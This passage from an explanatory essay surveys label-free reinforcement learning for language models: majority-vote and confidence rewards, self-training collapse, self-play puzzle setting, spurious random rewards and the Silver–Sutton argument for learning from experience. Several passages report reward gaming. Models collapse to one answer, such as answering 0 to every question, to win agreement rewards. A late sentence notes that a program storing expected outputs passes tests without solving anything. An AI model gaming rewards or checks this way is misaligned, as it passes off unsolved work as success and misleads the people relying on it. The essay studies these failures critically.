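*No Free Lunch* (2025), another study of these methods, describes them as replacing external rewards with internally generated feedback, and as not strictly reinforcement learning in the traditional sense. The algorithm stays the same, since Intuitor still runs GRPO and changes only the reward. But the objection makes sense if a reward has to be outside the learner's control, as Sutton and Barto hold, because Intuitor's reward is computed from the same parameters it is used to train.

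A second model can judge the learner's answers in place of the learner itself. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) rewards answers to which a separate model assigns high probability. This method also works for open-ended instructions, which have no final answer to vote on, and it improved models from four families. However, the second model probably learned from much of the same text as the learner.

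### Why long self-training collapses

A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can get the highest reward by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes, and at first it improved about as much as with training on the correct answers. On a set of 17,398 problems, its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while agreement among its answers kept rising. After the drop, the model produced nearly random text followed by a standard final answer that hardly depended on the question.

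*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller Qwen model that was asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but then answered 0. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel. Because all its attempts agreed, it got the full reward. Errors like this cannot cancel out, because they push the model in the same direction on every question.

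He et al. compared five rewards based on votes or confidence, and all eventually failed. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition. Even with the most stable settings, a model trained on votes collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Collapse also depended on the size of the training set. Over 600 steps, models trained on 128 problems or fewer did not collapse, while those trained on 512 or more did. One model improved on other tests even after training on 32 problems where nearly all the initial majority votes were wrong. He et al. suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour. These results support using TTRL on small test sets but count against training on unlimited unlabelled questions.

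In one comparison, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps of self-training, and those that lasted longer tended to improve more from ordinary training with true answers. This suggests that how well self-training works depends largely on what the model had learned beforehand.

Outside information can delay or prevent the collapse. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that adding some labelled questions kept training stable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check answers, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. Researchers have not settled in theory when votes alone are enough, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) described the lack of a formal account as an obstacle to designing such methods.

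### Models that write their own questions

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model also sets its own programming puzzles. It might write a program that doubles a number and adds three, and choose 5 as the input. A code executor runs the program, checks that it is valid, safe and deterministic, and records the output, 13. The model may then have to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits several input-output pairs. The executor checks the answer in each case.

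According to *SPADE*, the process starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The reward for setting a puzzle is 1 minus the model's average success rate, so a puzzle that it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75. (A puzzle that it never solves earns nothing, since the model could otherwise profit from setting impossible ones.)

R-Zero, also from 2025, uses two copies of a model. The challenger writes mathematics questions, the solver answers each one several times, and the solver's majority vote becomes the label. The challenger earns the most reward when about half of the solver's attempts agree. Such questions are hard enough to be useful, but the solver's votes on them are unreliable. If a question has only two possible answers and the solver is split evenly between them, the label is no better than a coin toss. This may be one reason R-Zero's progress levels off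 after a few rounds, as *SPADE* reports. Absolute Zero avoids the problem because its executor is as reliable on hard puzzles as on easy ones.

Several successors bring in more outside information. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes R-Few, which uses some labelled examples, and SPICE, which draws questions and reference answers from documents. In DARC (2026), the teacher and student share parameters, but only the teacher sees the source document. Agent0 gives the solver tools but still trains it on majority votes. Other methods extend self-play to tasks without checkable answers. *G-Zero* (2026) applies it to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver.

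| Training method | Who or what sets the task | Who or what gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The program, by playing itself | The rules of the game |
| Human preferences | People | A reward model trained on people's choices |
| Verifier | Usually people | A program, often with a reference answer |
| TTRL | People | A vote among the model's answers |
| Intuitor | People | The model's confidence |
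| Absolute Zero | The model | A code executor |
| R-Zero | A copy of the model | A vote among the solver's answers |
| SPICE | The model, from documents | Reference answers from the documents |

R-Zero comes closest to a closed loop, since the two copies supply all the questions and answers once training begins. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports a finding that self-play collapses by default unless developers filter the data and tie the rewards to something outside the model.

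### Rewards without information

A model's score can rise even when its rewards don't depend on its answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
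| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with odds of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A random reward has the same average whatever the model writes, so with a baseline, the average policy gradient is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to GRPO's limits on how far an update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old value. A token with a probability of 90% would have an unreachable upper limit of 108%, while the update stops raising a token's probability from 1% once it reaches 1.2%. The upper limit therefore restrains unlikely tokens but not very likely ones, so training can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

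One such habit was writing out computer code while reasoning, although the model could not run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest, and training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. But this change alone cannot explain the 21.4-point gain. If both accuracies had stayed the same, raising the share to 90% would have brought the score to 57.6%, and even using code every time would have brought it only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points.

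The test problems may also have been in the model's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model could do this on a newer test. When the researchers trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

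*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the explanation as unsettled, partly because another study found that the limits in GRPO have too small an effect to be the explanation and that random rewards can help models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used exactly the same answers and random rewards to train two versions of OLMo-2, one of which had already received additional training on text. The results differed, so the explanation must involve what each version had learned earlier.

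These findings weaken many claims of learning without a teacher. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, majority voting gained 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than random rewards, so most of the gain is poor evidence that the model learned anything from the votes. TTRL often didn't improve models outside the Qwen family when they tested it, although Zuo and colleagues had reported gains for Llama and Mistral models. A convincing test would compare the method with random rewards, using several families of models and questions that none of them had seen.

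It would also need to specify which stage of training had no teacher. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so a model that improves with them is using mathematics it learned in earlier training, largely on text that people wrote.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton want agents to depend much less on people. The argument of Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, runs roughly as follows:

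1. Current AI systems learn mainly from human text, examples and preferences.
2. In mathematics, coding and science, what they can learn from this material is "rapidly approaching a limit", in a phrase that Crouse (2025) quotes in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*
3. The most interesting advances lie beyond what people now understand, so existing human data cannot contain them.
4. An agent that acts and observes the results produces new data, which will eventually exceed the human supply.
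5. Agents should therefore learn mainly from long streams of experience, with rewards based on the effects of their actions instead of people's advance judgement.

Human ratings do have the weakness described in the last step. A chemist who reads a plan for making a drug can reward only what looks promising on paper, whereas a reward based on the measured yield could favor a plan that no chemist expected to work. But somebody still has to decide to measure the yield.

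AlphaProof learned to prove theorems by interacting with a formal proof system. According to He and colleagues, it trained on millions of mathematical problems that a program had translated into formal language. The proof system checked its proofs, but many of the problems still came from people.

In 2026, Sutton and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that training on synthetic data is "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation. On this view, an agent's knowledge is only an approximation, which it must keep correcting as it meets new parts of the world. Javed also objected to synthetic data, asking who would decide what to generate if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday.

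Sonya Huang replied that some self-driving cars had trained mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting the simulator, and that an agent should learn from simulators it builds and corrects itself. Absolute Zero partly addresses his objection, since its model could keep writing puzzles without engineers present. It does not address Sutton's objection, because the model's environment consists entirely of short programs.

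Continual learning requires a solution to catastrophic forgetting. Sutton proposes giving every weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely change when the agent learns something new. The network would also keep adding units with random weights and retain the useful ones. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", but the founders say they still hope to build the full system over the next few years.

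### Does experience need a human start?

Patel replied to Sutton that pre-training on human text makes useful experience possible, because it lets a model get some answers right. The earlier arithmetic on rare successes supports this. A model that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from, while one that is right one time in 20 will succeed at least once in most groups of 32 attempts.

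Sutton rejected this view. He argued that a prior has to be a prior for something, and that a language model has no actual knowledge to start with because nothing in its framework defines what makes an action good. This is a fair description of pre-training, which gives the model no feedback on the effects of its actions. But once a verifier defines success, we can measure how often a pre-trained model succeeds, and pre-training does give it a head start, whether or not we call that knowledge.

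AlphaZero started without human games, which seems to count against Patel. Its first games were nearly random, but whenever one side lost the other won, so it still had wins to learn from. Proving a theorem involves no weak opponent to beat, and random text almost never contains a valid proof. Human text is therefore more useful for tasks at which an untrained model would hardly ever succeed.

The disagreement at Oak Lab is narrower than it appears from the argument with Patel. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers could do as much pre-training as they liked. His only objection was that the model stops learning when people start using it. Sutton likewise sees no conflict in principle between prior knowledge and learning.

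### Is a checker an external teacher?

The rules of chess act as a critic rather than an external teacher, because they don't specify the best move or set the network's weights. This critic cannot be wrong, because checkmate is a win by definition.

A code checker is also a critic if it reports only whether a program passed its tests. Unlike the rules of chess, however, the tests can fail to check everything their author wanted. A program that stores the expected outputs will pass them all without solving the problem. The tests therefore transmit the author's oversights to the model along with the author's knowledge.

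The same checker can also supply answers. When Absolute Zero's executor finds that the output is 13, the model learns only whether its own prediction was correct. If a developer instead trained the model to produce "13", the executor would be supplying the correct answer and would count as an external teacher, even though nobody had worked out the answer by hand.

By Gros's definition, the answer depends on who changes the parameters. A chess program that carries its own update rule could keep learning after its makers left, but the language models in these experiments could not, because engineers start their training and decide when it ends. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping self-training before it collapses, and suggest finding the right moment by testing the model on a small set of questions with known answers.
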